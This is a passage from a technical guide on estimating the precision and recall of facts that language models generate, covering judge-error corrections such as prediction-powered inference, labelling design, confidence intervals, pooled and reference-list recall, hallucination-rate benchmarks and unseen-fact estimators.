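In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) defend the Rogan–Gladen correction because it remains valid when the labelled sample and the full collection contain different shares of true facts. This assumes that the judge's errors depend only on whether a fact is true. The results for DBpedia and MMLU-Pro suggest that this assumption is often unrealistic, so each system needs its own labels.

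### Prediction-powered inference

With a random labelled sample from the same system, the evaluator no longer has to borrow any error rates. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, measures the check's average error on the labelled facts and subtracts it from the score on the unlabelled ones. Let f be 1 if the check accepts a fact and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 if people judge it true and 0 otherwise. With N unlabelled and n labelled facts:

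precision = mean of f over the N facts − mean of (f − y) over the n facts

95% interval = precision ± 1.96 × √(var(f − y)/n + var(f)/N)

Here var is the variance. Suppose a check accepts 70% of 10,000 facts, and people label 100 more facts from the same crawl:

| | People judge true | People judge false |
|---|---|---|
| Check accepts | 68 | 3 |
| Check rejects | 9 | 20 |

The check accepts 71 of the 100 hand-labelled facts and people accept 77, so the check is 6 points too low on average. Adding these 6 points to the check's 70% acceptance rate on the 10,000 facts gives a precision of 76%. If f is the check's verdict and y is the human label, each 1 for accept and 0 for reject, the variance of f − y is 0.1164. The 95% margin of error is therefore 1.96 × √(0.1164/100 + 0.21/10,000), or 6.7 points.

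PPI has a smaller margin than the hand labels alone only if the check agrees with people often enough. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the check a weight λ:

precision = share true among the n facts + λ × (share accepted among the N facts − share accepted among the n facts)

Setting the weight λ to 0 ignores the check, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the check is biased. The best weight here is about 0.64, which gives 76.4%.

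The formula from the start of this section gives the same answer when we use this system's own rates. In the sample, 68 of 71 accepted facts and 9 of 29 rejected facts are true, so precision is 0.7 × 68/71 + 0.3 × 9/29, or 76.4%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that for yes-or-no verdicts the two methods are equivalent in large samples, and that no standard method has a smaller margin of error.

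| Method, with the same 100 labels | Estimated precision | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Check without correction | 70.0% | ±0.9 points |
| Hand labels only | 77.0% | ±8.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 75.7% | ±8.6 |
| PPI | 76.0% | ±6.7 |
| PPI++ | 76.4% | ±5.9 |

The uncorrected score has by far the smallest margin, but that margin covers only sampling error, not the check's mistakes. To get a margin of 5.9 points from hand labels alone, people would have to label about 190 facts instead of 100.

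A weak judge saves much less hand-labelling. Chen and colleagues tested the methods with judges whose J was between 0.14 and 0.46, on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two AI answers. They used 10% of the votes as labels, which gave 41 to 49 per comparison. The 90% intervals were on average 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with PPI and 27 to 30 with PPI++. By the usual formula, these labels alone would give intervals of about 24 to 26 points, so the judges seem to have added nothing.

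PPI also can't correct a comparison when the judge is very poor. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly found that Gemma was ahead, but it estimated the lead at 15 points instead of 4.8, and its interval excluded the true value.

### Drawing and using the labels

A single correction for a whole crawl can hide large differences within it, such as a check that rejects many true facts about obscure people. The evaluator can allow for this as follows:

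1. Divide each system's facts into strata by depth and popularity, as in the sampling plan described earlier.
2. Run the check on all the facts, or on a large random sample from each stratum, and record the share it accepts.
3. Draw random accepted facts and random rejected facts from each stratum.
4. Have people label these facts without seeing the check's verdict.
5. Calculate each stratum's precision from its own labels and weight the results by the strata's shares of all facts.

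For stratum h, let W_h be its share of all facts and a_h the share of its facts that the check accepts. Let u_h be the share of labelled accepted facts that are true, and v_h the same share for rejected facts. With n_h accepted and m_h rejected facts labelled:

precision = Σ W_h (a_h u_h + (1 − a_h) v_h)

standard error = √(Σ W_h² (a_h² u_h(1 − u_h)/n_h + (1 − a_h)² v_h(1 − v_h)/m_h))

This assumes that the check has judged enough facts to make the error in a_h negligible. As an example, take one system with 200 labels.

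| Stratum | Share of facts | Accepted by the check | True among labelled accepted facts | True among labelled rejected facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 30% | 85% | 49 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Obscure | 70% | 50% | 44 of 50 | 15 of 50 |

The corrected precision is 89.3% for the popular stratum and 59.0% for the obscure one. Overall, it is 68.1% ± 5.6 points, up from 60.5% before correction. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the obscure facts, so any further labels should go to them.

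The number of cells grows quickly. Two systems with three depths, two levels of popularity and two verdicts have 24 cells, so 50 labels per cell would require 1,200 in total. Merging some strata is usually better than leaving a cell with only a few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, an August 2026 study of recommendation systems, estimated the specificity for one film catalogue from only three labelled titles. The Rogan–Gladen correction then put three of the four results below zero.

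A cell with no observed errors may still have a nonzero error rate. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) recommends exact Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are calculated directly from the binomial distribution, for estimating low error rates. If all 50 accepted facts in a sample are true, the interval still includes error rates of up to 7%.

### How much 100 labels can show

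The usual margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is known as the Wald interval. It works badly when precision is close to 100%. Marchesin and Silvello (2024), in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, give the example of a collection with a true precision of 90%, from which someone samples 30 facts that all happen to be true. The Wald interval then runs from 100% to 100%. They recommend the Wilson interval instead, which runs from 89% to 100% here. Its formula is:

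(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| True facts among 100 labelled | Wald interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40.2% to 59.8% | 40.4% to 59.6% |
| 75 | 66.5% to 83.5% | 65.7% to 82.5% |
| 90 | 84.1% to 95.9% | 82.6% to 94.5% |
| 100 | 100% to 100% | 96.3% to 100% |

A sample of 100 is therefore enough to distinguish a precision of 75% from one of 95%, but not from one of 80%. At a precision of 75%, a margin of 5 points takes about 290 labels and a margin of 2 points about 1,800. Comparing two systems takes more labels, because the errors in both estimates affect the difference. If each system's estimate has a margin of 5.9 points, the difference between them has a margin of 8.3 points.

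Published sample sizes may not apply to other cases. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels give an interval less than 10 points wide for a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity that accepts 30% of the answers. But the corrected accuracy here is zero, so cutting off negative values removes about half of the interval. If the same judge accepted 70% of the answers, 200 labels would give an interval about 16 points wide.

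Marchesin and Silvello (2025) later proposed Bayesian credible intervals in *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation*. The method starts with a prior distribution for the precision and updates it with the labels. A 95% credible interval contains the true precision with 95% probability if the prior and the model are right. For 75 true facts out of 100 and a uniform prior, the credible interval is almost the same as the Wilson interval.

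### Cheaper labels for large collections

Researchers were trying to reduce the labelling work for knowledge graphs (databases of triples) long before anyone crawled a language model. *KGEval* (2016) used logical links between facts to infer the labels of some facts from others. In one small example, people labelled three of eight facts, and the program inferred enough of the other labels to find the correct precision of 75%. However, according to Marchesin and colleagues, the method scales poorly and an early error can spread to other facts.

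In *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation* (2019), Gao, Li and colleagues returned to random sampling but grouped the facts by subject, so that a labeller could identify a subject once and then check several facts about it. They assume it takes about 45 seconds to identify a subject and 25 seconds to check a fact. Labelling 300 facts would then take 5.8 hours if they covered 300 subjects, but 3.3 hours if they covered 100.

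Facts about the same subject are often right or wrong together, for example when the model has confused two people. Treating the 300 facts as independent would therefore make the interval too narrow. One remedy is a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole groups at random, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For a crawl, each group would be the facts about one subject. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) grouped reviews by the scientific paper they discussed and drew 10,000 times, also varying the judge's sensitivity and specificity each time.

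Marchesin and colleagues used language models only to decide which facts people should label. Four models judged every fact from memory, and the program averaged their votes for each subject. It then grouped subjects with similar averages into strata and sampled from each. Only human labels entered the final estimate, so the models' mistakes could make the strata less useful but couldn't directly bias the result.

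| Collection | Labels for a margin of 5 points without strata | With strata from four models |
|---|---|---|
| NELL | 116 | 54 |
| DBpedia | 224 | 195 |
| FactBench | 252 | 200 |

With three experts per fact at $5.71 each, this would reduce the estimated cost for NELL from $1,987 to $926. The saving for DBpedia was much smaller because the models' votes gave little information about which subjects had errors.

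The procedure added labels until the margin fell to 5 points, which may have introduced a slight bias. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average estimate for DBpedia was 87%, compared with a true precision of 85%. When a sample happens to contain few errors, its interval is narrower and labelling stops sooner, which probably explains the difference. Fixing the number of labels in advance avoids this problem.

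### When people disagree or cannot decide

These corrections all treat the human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues state this assumption, supposing that people agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. If a labeller rejects 10% of true facts and accepts 5% of false ones, a collection with 80% precision will appear to have 73%. More labels from the same person would narrow the interval around 73% without moving it closer to 80%.

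Disagreement between labellers can change the estimated precision as much as the correction does. The two labellers in the study by Amatya and colleagues agreed on 78% of the claims they judged. If all their disagreements went in the same direction, one person's labels would give a precision 22 percentage points higher than the other's. An evaluator can calculate the corrected precision separately from each person's labels to see how much the result depends on who did the labelling.

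Taking the majority answer of three labellers reduces random mistakes. If each labeller is wrong on 15% of the facts, independently of the others, the majority is wrong on about 6%. But labellers who read the same misleading web page will probably make the same mistake. *Annotating Ambiguous Images* (2023) describes a consensus of three people as uncertain and one of ten or more as reasonable, though it studied images, some of which have no clearly correct label.

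Extra labellers also reduce the number of facts that a fixed number of judgements can cover. With 300 judgements, one person can label 300 facts, which gives a margin of error of about 5 points at a precision of 75%, while three people can each label the same 100, which gives a margin of 8.5 points. A reasonable compromise is for one person to label every fact and a second to label a random 100 of them, with a third settling disagreements. The facts labelled twice also provide a measure of agreement to report.

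Labellers should search for evidence themselves and should not see the check's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the verdict on the labelling form and acknowledges that seeing it biases people's answers towards it. This bias makes the check look more accurate than it is, so the correction is too small.

Even careful labellers can't decide whether some facts are true. In the hand check of GPTKB v1.5, 75 of 100 triples were true, 14 false and 11 undecidable. Hu and colleagues explain that most undecidable triples in their evaluations had parts that made no sense. More searching can't settle these, but it might settle a triple that is clear and only lacks evidence, so labellers should record the two cases separately. A database builder may want to count meaningless triples as errors, because nobody can use them.

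Hand labels can narrow the range for precision when people can decide facts that the check found unverifiable. For facts that people can't decide either, the evaluator can only report a range, as in the previous section. Suppose a check labels 68% of the facts true, 1% false and 31% unverifiable, and people then find that 95% of the first group, 10% of the second and 60% of the third are true. Precision is 0.68 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.10 + 0.31 × 0.60, or 83%. Without hand labels for the unverifiable group, precision could be anywhere from 65% to 96%. If people label 100 facts from that group, it adds only about 3 points to the margin of error.

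## Measuring recall with counts, ratios and reference lists

Multiplying the number of distinct facts in a model's output by the corrected precision gives the number of true facts, which is the numerator of recall. For example, 10,000 distinct facts at a precision of 76% include about 7,600 true ones. The denominator is harder to get, so some evaluators leave it out and others replace it with a list of facts they can write down.

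### What a count can show

Cohen and colleagues reported "recall without the denominator", a count of verified facts. They rejected the number of facts in Wikidata as a denominator because Wikidata's coverage is low and very uneven. Their choice follows the custom in open information extraction, where programs collect facts from text without a fixed list of relations and researchers report how many the programs found. They wrote that it was "still unclear how to measure knowledge coverage".

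A count sets a lower limit on what the model can produce with a given prompt, which may be all a database builder needs. It can also show how the facts are spread across subjects. Across people in the validation set, the number of facts the crawl extracted for each person correlated at 0.61 with the number in Wikidata, although the crawl treated famous and obscure people the same way.

A count of facts can't show what share is missing. The validation entities included both Barack Obama and Eike von Repgow, a medieval German writer on law. Thirteen facts may cover a large part of what is known about von Repgow but only a tiny part of what is known about Obama.

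Counts are also easy to inflate with duplicates, such as the five names for the Elbe, or with trivial facts. The GPTKB prompt requires at least one "instanceOf" triple for every named entity, so a crawl of a million entities can gain a million facts such as (Marie Curie, instanceOf, human). Splitting facts more finely also raises the count. "Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel" can count as one fact or as five: the prize, its field, its year and each of the two people she shared it with.

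### Comparing two systems without the denominator

A count becomes more useful when two systems face the same set T of true facts. Let A and B be the sets of distinct true facts that they produce. Then:

recall of A / recall of B = (|A| / |T|) / (|B| / |T|) = |A| / |B|

Two methods' recalls can be compared without knowing |T|, because it cancels when one recall is divided by the other. In the validation test of Cohen and colleagues, the full LMCRAWL method had 13.0 verified facts per entity, and the simple version that pooled three randomised answers had 22.2. Both started from the same 20 entities, so T is the set of true facts about those entities in both cases. The full method therefore had 13.0/22.2, or 59%, of the simple version's recall.

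| True facts per entity (assumed) | Recall of the full method | Recall of the simple version |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 52% | 89% |
| 100 | 13% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 2.2% |

The ratio also implies that the full method's recall was at most 59%, because the simple version's recall can't exceed 100%.

It is slightly unclear whether these numbers include false facts, because the paper defines them as verified facts but compares them to the usual counts of generated facts. If they do, we need to multiply each by its precision, which gives 11.5 and 14.4 true facts and a ratio of 0.80. The sample is also small, with only 20 entities. If we treat the two results as independent, the published standard deviations give a 95% interval of about 0.42 to 0.75 for the ratio of 0.59. The real interval is probably narrower because both versions used the same entities.

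The ratio is only as accurate as the counts of true facts. GPTKB and GPTKB v1.5 have about 100 million triples each. According to the web checks, between 31% and 92% of GPTKB's triples are true, and between 75.5% and 80.5% of GPTKB v1.5's. The ratio of their true triples could therefore be from 0.39 to 1.23, so we can't tell which has the higher recall. The comparison also requires the same rules for splitting and merging facts in both systems. If one system splits its sentences into twice as many facts, the ratio doubles in its favor.

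Finally, the ratio applies to totals, not to average recall per entity. Suppose two systems state facts about a famous person and an obscure one.

| | True facts | Found by System X | Found by System Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous person | 100 | 50 | 40 |
| Obscure person | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 110 | 51 | 48 |

System X has slightly higher overall recall, at 46% compared with 44% for System Y. But its average recall per person is only 30%, compared with 60% for System Y. The unknown denominators don't cancel in this average, so an evaluator who cares equally about every entity can't use the ratio.

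### Pooling the facts of several systems

Pooling builds a denominator out of the systems' own facts. Researchers who evaluate search engines have long used this method because nobody can read every document in a large collection. For facts, it works as follows:

1. Several systems generate facts about the same subjects.
2. The evaluator removes the false facts and merges duplicates, both within and across systems.
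3. The union of the remaining facts is the pool.
4. Each system's recall is its number of facts in the pool divided by the size of the pool.

Suppose System A generates 600 true facts and System B generates 500, with 300 in common. Pooling them gives 600 + 500 − 300 = 800 distinct facts, so pooled recall is 75% for A and 62.5% for B. If there are 2,000 true facts in total, actual recall is only 30% and 25%. Pooled recall is always at least as high as actual recall, because the pool leaves out any true facts that every system missed.

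The ratio between A and B is 1.2 in both cases, the same as the ratio of their counts, 600/500. Pooling therefore adds nothing to the comparison of two members beyond what their counts show. It does, however, show which facts each system missed and set an upper limit on each system's recall.

Systems that didn't contribute to the pool get unfairly low scores. Suppose System C also has 500 true facts, but only 200 of them are in the pool. Its pooled recall is 200/800, or 25%, although it found as many true facts as B. Adding C's other 300 facts increases the pool to 1,100 and gives B and C a recall of 45% each, but it lowers A's from 75% to 55%. Scores from different versions of a pool are therefore not comparable.

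An evaluator can test for this bias by removing the facts that only one system contributed to the pool and then rescoring that system. In the pool of A and B, removing B's unique facts would leave A's 600 facts, and B's recall would fall from 62.5% to 50%. A large drop means that a new system would be at a similar disadvantage.

It helps to pool systems that are as different as possible. Models trained on much the same web pages will probably miss many of the same facts, which makes the pool too small and each system's estimated recall too high. The next section uses the amount of overlap between systems to estimate how many facts they all missed and extrapolate a total.

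### Choosing a target number of facts

F1@K replaces the unknown denominator with a chosen number K. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low. The measure comes from the 2024 work that introduced SAFE, the checker based on Google Search. If S is the number of supported claims in an answer, then:

recall at K = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall at K / (precision + recall at K)

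F1@K is zero if no claim is supported. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare methods for correcting errors in long answers, and sets K to the median number of atomic claims.

The choice of K can decide which of two answers is better.

| Answer | Precision | F1@20 | F1@40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, with 18 of 20 claims supported | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Long, with 40 of 60 claims supported | 67% | 80% | 80% |

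Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, object that a median over models' answers makes the target depend on the models under evaluation. Adding a few wordy models to the comparison raises K and lowers the recall of other models whose answers haven't changed.

A single K also suits some subjects better than others. If only eight facts are known about a person, recall at 20 can't exceed 40%, while for a famous person 20 facts are enough for 100%. Recall at K only counts facts, up to a limit, so 20 claims about Marie Curie's relatives would score the same as 20 about her life and research. It therefore can't show whether an answer leaves out anything important.

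### Matching an answer to a reference list

To find out which facts are missing, an evaluator needs a list of true facts to compare with the model's output. If this list were a random sample of T, recall on the list would be an unbiased estimate of recall on T. For example, if a model produced 300 of 1,000 randomly sampled true facts, its estimated recall would be 30%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. But evaluators can't draw a random sample of T because they have no complete list of it. Real lists contain mostly well-documented facts, which models are probably more likely to produce, so recall on such a list is likely to be higher than recall on T.

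Matching is another source of error. A reference list of European film directors may include Federico Fellini, while the model's answer mentions only "Il Maestro", his nickname, and his film Eight and a Half. A string match misses this. If the answer names Jean-Luc Godard only as someone who inspired another director, a string match wrongly counts Godard as one of the model's answers. Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei (2025), in *LongRecall*, use these examples to explain a method with several steps:

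1. Split the reference and the model's answer into facts of similar size that make sense on their own.
2. For each reference fact, find the generated facts with the most similar wording.
3. Ask a language model whether any of these facts, alone or together, entail the reference fact. If so, count it as covered.
4. If not, look for generated facts with a similar meaning, using embeddings, and ask again.

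The team tested this on three sets of questions. QAMPARI and RoMQA ask for lists of entities and average 13 and 108 correct answers per question, respectively. ExpertQA has paragraphs on specialist subjects, with about six claims each. The table shows the results for a representative sample of matches from QAMPARI. The last column is the number of matches a method reported divided by the number of real matches.

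| Method | Reported matches that are real | Real matches found | Reported matches per real match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for the exact name | 76% | 80% | 1.05 |
| One long prompt to Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36% | 92% | 2.56 |
| LongRecall with Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78% | 96% | 1.23 |
| LongRecall with Qwen 2.5 32B | 90% | 91% | 1.01 |

An evaluator who put the full reference list and the full list of facts from the model's answer into one long prompt would overestimate recall by a factor of about 2.6. A typical mistake was to match a reference fact to itself instead of to a fact in the model's answer. Searching for exact names gives nearly the right total number of matches, but only because false matches and missed matches almost cancel out. On RoMQA they don't, and the total is only 0.75 times the true number.

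LongRecall was much less reliable on ExpertQA. The Qwen version found only 44% of the real matches, and 74% of its reported matches were real, so it would underestimate recall by about 40%. These figures may be slightly too favourable because the sample contained only pairs that at least one method had matched, which leaves out real matches that every method missed. Llama 3.3 70B gave the final verdict on each pair, and its verdicts agreed well with the team's own labels on 80 QAMPARI pairs (kappa 0.87).

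The choice of matching method can affect measured recall more than the differences between models do. Of 5,687 QAMPARI reference facts, 689 had a match in GPT-4o's answers according to every method, and 2,373 had one according to at least one method. GPT-4o's recall would therefore be 12% if all the methods had to find a match, or 42% if one was enough.

The QAMPARI lists come from Wikipedia tables and knowledge graphs, so they have the same kinds of gaps as other databases, and better matching can't fill those gaps. If a model names a correct director who isn't on the list, its measured recall stays the same.

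### Building a list from documents and weighting it

Most subjects have no ready-made list of facts, so Jafari and colleagues built one for each question. Their program retrieves documents from Wikipedia or a search engine, extracts atomic facts and merges near-duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question (r) and for its salience, meaning how central it is to the topic (s). The importance of a fact is:

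importance = α(r − 1)/4 + β(s − 1)/4

Here α and β set the relative weight of the two ratings. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all facts on the list. The following example uses three facts about Marie Curie, with made-up ratings and α = β = 1.

| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| She won the Nobel Prize in Physics | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
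| She was born in Warsaw | 5 | 4 | 1.75 |
| She spent her honeymoon cycling | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

Ordinary recall is 67% both for an answer with the prize and the birthplace and for one with the prize and the honeymoon. Weighted recall is 94% (3.75/4) for the first answer and 56% for the second. Weighting reduces the influence of trivial facts, but it relies on a language model to identify them.

The team tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, on three sets of questions. The ranges below are for ordinary, unweighted recall.

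| Questions | Reference facts per question | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 11.4 | 6–14% | 3–11% |
| LongFact (38 topics) | 7.4 | 29–39% | 30–44% |
| LongForm (varied writing tasks) | 10.2 | 20–33% | 4–9% |

The paper concludes that models are much better at precision than at recall. This is true of the biographies and LongForm, but three of the six models had higher recall than precision on LongFact. For example, GPT-4o-mini had a recall of 42.6% and a precision of 38.6%.

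The low figures probably reflect the reference lists as much as the models. With about 11 reference facts per biography, the best recall amounts to little more than one fact. The prompt for extracting these facts specified new insights or "something unusual about the topic" and excluded general statements, so an ordinary biography would not necessarily include the same details. Precision was low mainly because the retrieved documents didn't mention most of the claims, and they contradicted only a minority.

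The team also shortened the lists to the one or five most important facts. Models covered these better than the full lists, so the facts they omitted were more often peripheral. But importance is judged only among the facts the search found. If no retrieved document mentions a scientist's main discovery, an answer can omit it and still have a weighted recall of 100%.

### BeQu and its larger collection of documents

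BeQu, the benchmark of Giordano and Razniewski, uses a larger collection of documents for each entity: the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages. Llama 4 Scout extracts reference triples from the article and the web pages' search snippets. To measure recall, Gemma 4 26B judges whether the full set of generated triples entails each sampled reference triple. To measure precision, Gemma compares each sampled generated triple with the ten most relevant passages in the collection.

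GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 of the 20 models, with a precision of 67.1% and a recall of 26.4%. Recall could be lower against a longer reference list. In a test on 100 entities, 20 web pages contained 41% of the information in 200 pages. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest recall, 34.9%. Its recall would fall to about 14% if it covered none of the additional facts in the 200 pages, and would stay at 34.9% if it covered them equally well. The true value is probably in between, since facts found only on later pages tend to be more obscure.

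BeQu has both counts and a reference list, so it can also be used to test the ratio argument. The table compares each model's recall with the product of its precision and its number of triples about 500 entities.

| Model | Supported triples (estimate) | Relative to GPT-5.4 | Recall | Relative to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6,700 | 1.00 | 26.4% | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8,800 | 1.31 | 34.9% | 1.32 |
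| GPT-5 Mini | 4,800 | 0.72 | 19.2% | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5,400 | 0.81 | 24.5% | 0.93 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 8,200 | 1.22 | 26.9% | 1.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 9,900 | 1.48 | 16.6% | 0.63 |

The two ratios are almost identical for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini but very different for Qwen. Qwen would rank first among these models by count, but its recall is the lowest. One likely reason is that it generated up to 2,101 triples for a single entity. Many of these may repeat or split the same facts, and the totals still include any such duplicates. The estimate is also unreliable for such uneven output because the precision sample weighted every entity equally. A count of raw triples is therefore not a safe substitute for a count of distinct true facts.

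Recall in BeQu also depends on how much a model writes and on the prompt. Raising Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning effort from low to high reduced the number of entities for which it returned nothing from 90 to 15, out of 500, and increased the number of triples per entity from 11 to 23. A prompt that restricted GPT-5.4 to a list of relations from Schema.org, a standard vocabulary for web pages, raised its precision from 54.9% to 77.3% but lowered its recall from 24.6% to 11.7%.

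In a separate test with 100 entities from each of ten categories, GPT-5.4 had a recall of 39.6% for events but only 13.5% for people. It returned an empty list for 32 of the people, which Giordano and Razniewski interpret as deliberate abstention, perhaps a result of safety training. Abstention can explain only part of the gap, because leaving out those 32 people would raise recall for people to about 20%, which is still only about half the figure for events.

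The judge adds some uncertainty, since it agreed with human labels on 83% of 200 triples and was sometimes too strict. For example, one model described the Ramal de Braga as a railway line and listed its connections, operator and length, but the judge did not count this as covering the reference fact that it is a branch line. An earlier experiment with a different judge measured GPT-5.4's recall at 34% for all but the most popular 5% of entities. The experiments also differed in other ways, but absolute recall figures from BeQu should be reported with the judge's name.

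### Fixed question sets

With a fixed set of questions, the denominator of recall is the number of questions. In *Systematic Assessment of Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Luo, Vu and colleagues (2023) turned the triples of four databases into questions and allowed for answers such as "I don't know". As in the legal test described earlier, precision is the share of correct answers among the questions answered, and recall is the share among all questions. If the answer key is right, this recall is exact, but it covers only the facts in the questions. Luo and colleagues assumed that their databases were complete and listed this as a limitation. They also left open how to score partial answers, such as one that names two of Marie Curie's 37 awards.

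The question format also affects the result. ChatGPT was tested on facts from Google-RE, a collection that includes birth dates and birthplaces. Its answers were right 77% of the time on true-or-false questions, 51% on questions with four options and 20% on questions without options. Guessing alone would give 50% on true-or-false questions and 25% on those with four options.

### Accuracy, precision and the hallucination rate

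*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, is a prominent example of a fixed question set. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An AI program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. The models being tested have no web search and are instructed to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

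Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of questions in these four groups. The benchmark uses two main rates:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Accuracy is the model's recall of the listed answers. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right, so it differs from the share of the model's answers that are wrong, which the name suggests. The published measures don't include precision, but if we leave out partially correct answers, we can calculate it from the same numbers as c / (c + i), where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones.

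Rates differed widely in late 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version without the easiest questions, lists Gemini 4 Argon at 4%, the lowest of any model. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. To compare their precision, suppose that both models answered 1,000 questions with an accuracy of 50%, a figure chosen for simplicity.

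| | Hallucination rate of 59% | Hallucination rate of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 500 | 500 |
| Incorrect | 295 | 20 |
| Partially correct or not attempted | 205 | 480 |
| Recall | 50% | 50% |
| Precision | 500/795 = 63% | 500/520 = 96% |

So a hallucination rate of 59% would mean that 37% of the definite answers were wrong. In general, if A is the accuracy and H the hallucination rate:

precision = A / (A + H(1 − A))

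Precision therefore depends on both rates. With H at 59%, it would be 30% for a model with an accuracy of 20%, and 78% for one with an accuracy of 68%, the highest in the October results. A low hallucination rate doesn't guarantee high precision. In the original 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and GPT-5 had one of 81%, but their precision was almost the same, at 42% and 44%. Haiku declined to answer far more often, but its accuracy was only 16%, compared with 39% for GPT-5.

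The formula also works with the benchmark's net score, which is accuracy minus the share of all questions answered incorrectly, in percentage points. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Solving A − 0.11(1 − A) = 0.54, where A is the accuracy, gives an accuracy of about 59% and therefore a precision of about 93%.

A model can also become more precise without losing recall. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate on the earlier set of questions fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. If accuracy were 50%, this drop would raise precision from 52% to 66%.

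These recall figures apply only to questions that the makers chose for their difficulty after testing candidates on models from many laboratories. A model that gets half of them right may therefore know a much larger share of the ordinary facts in the same fields. The figures also don't measure how many facts the model would mention without a question to prompt it; a crawl or BeQu measures that.

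## Estimating how many facts the model has not yet produced

Neither pooling nor a reference list can count the facts that every system and document missed. Ecologists face the same problem with species they never trap. In the early 1940s, after trapping butterflies in British Malaya for two years, the naturalist Alexander Steven Corbet wondered how many new species he would find in another two. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice and 44 three times. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) describes a formula that I. J. Good and George Toulmin published in 1956. It estimates how many new species a second period of the same length would yield by adding the numbers of species caught an odd number of times and subtracting the numbers caught an even number of times. For Corbet's butterflies, 118 − 74 + 44 − … gives 75 new species.

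For a language model, each fact produced, counting repeats, corresponds to a caught butterfly, and each distinct fact corresponds to a species. Facts seen only once or twice are more useful for estimating what is missing than facts that come up constantly, because there are probably others that were about as likely to appear but didn't. The method estimates how many distinct facts the model would eventually produce with the same prompt and settings. This is not the number of true facts in the world, and it can be smaller than the number the model has stored.

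### From rare facts to missing facts

Suppose we give a model the same prompt repeatedly and it produces n = 1,000 facts, counting each repeat as a separate draw. These draws contain S = 200 distinct facts, of which f₁ = 60 appear exactly once and f₂ = 25 exactly twice.

The Good–Turing formula, which Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next draw will be a fact already seen:

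coverage = 1 − f₁/n = 1 − 60/1,000 = 94%

Of the 1,000 draws, 60 produced a fact that no other draw produced, so about 6% of further draws should produce a new fact.

The Chao estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives the total number of facts. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* states it as:

total = S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂) = 200 + 0.999 × 3,600/50 = 272

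So about 72 facts are missing, and the model has produced 200/272, or 74%, of the total.

The term f₁²/(2f₂) comes from the probabilities of rare events. If a fact appears λ times on average in a sample of this size, the chances that it appears zero, one or two times are about e^−λ, λe^−λ and λ²e^−λ/2. Squaring the second and dividing by twice the third gives the first. The numbers of facts seen once and twice can therefore be used to estimate the number never seen, provided that all facts have the same λ. If they differ, the estimate tends to be too low. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies the method to music, notes that the estimated share of facts seen is then an upper bound, so in the example the model has produced at most about 74% of its facts.

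Chance adds further uncertainty. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 25 facts and a 95% interval of about 237 to 339 for the total.

### Why coverage is 94% when a quarter of the facts are missing

The 94% is the share of draws that produce a known fact, and the 74% is the share of all facts that are known. The 72 missing facts together account for only 6% of draws, so each has an average chance of about 1 in 1,200 per draw, compared with about 1 in 213 for each of the 200 known facts. The 94% helps in deciding whether further prompting is worth the money, and the 74% measures how complete the list is.

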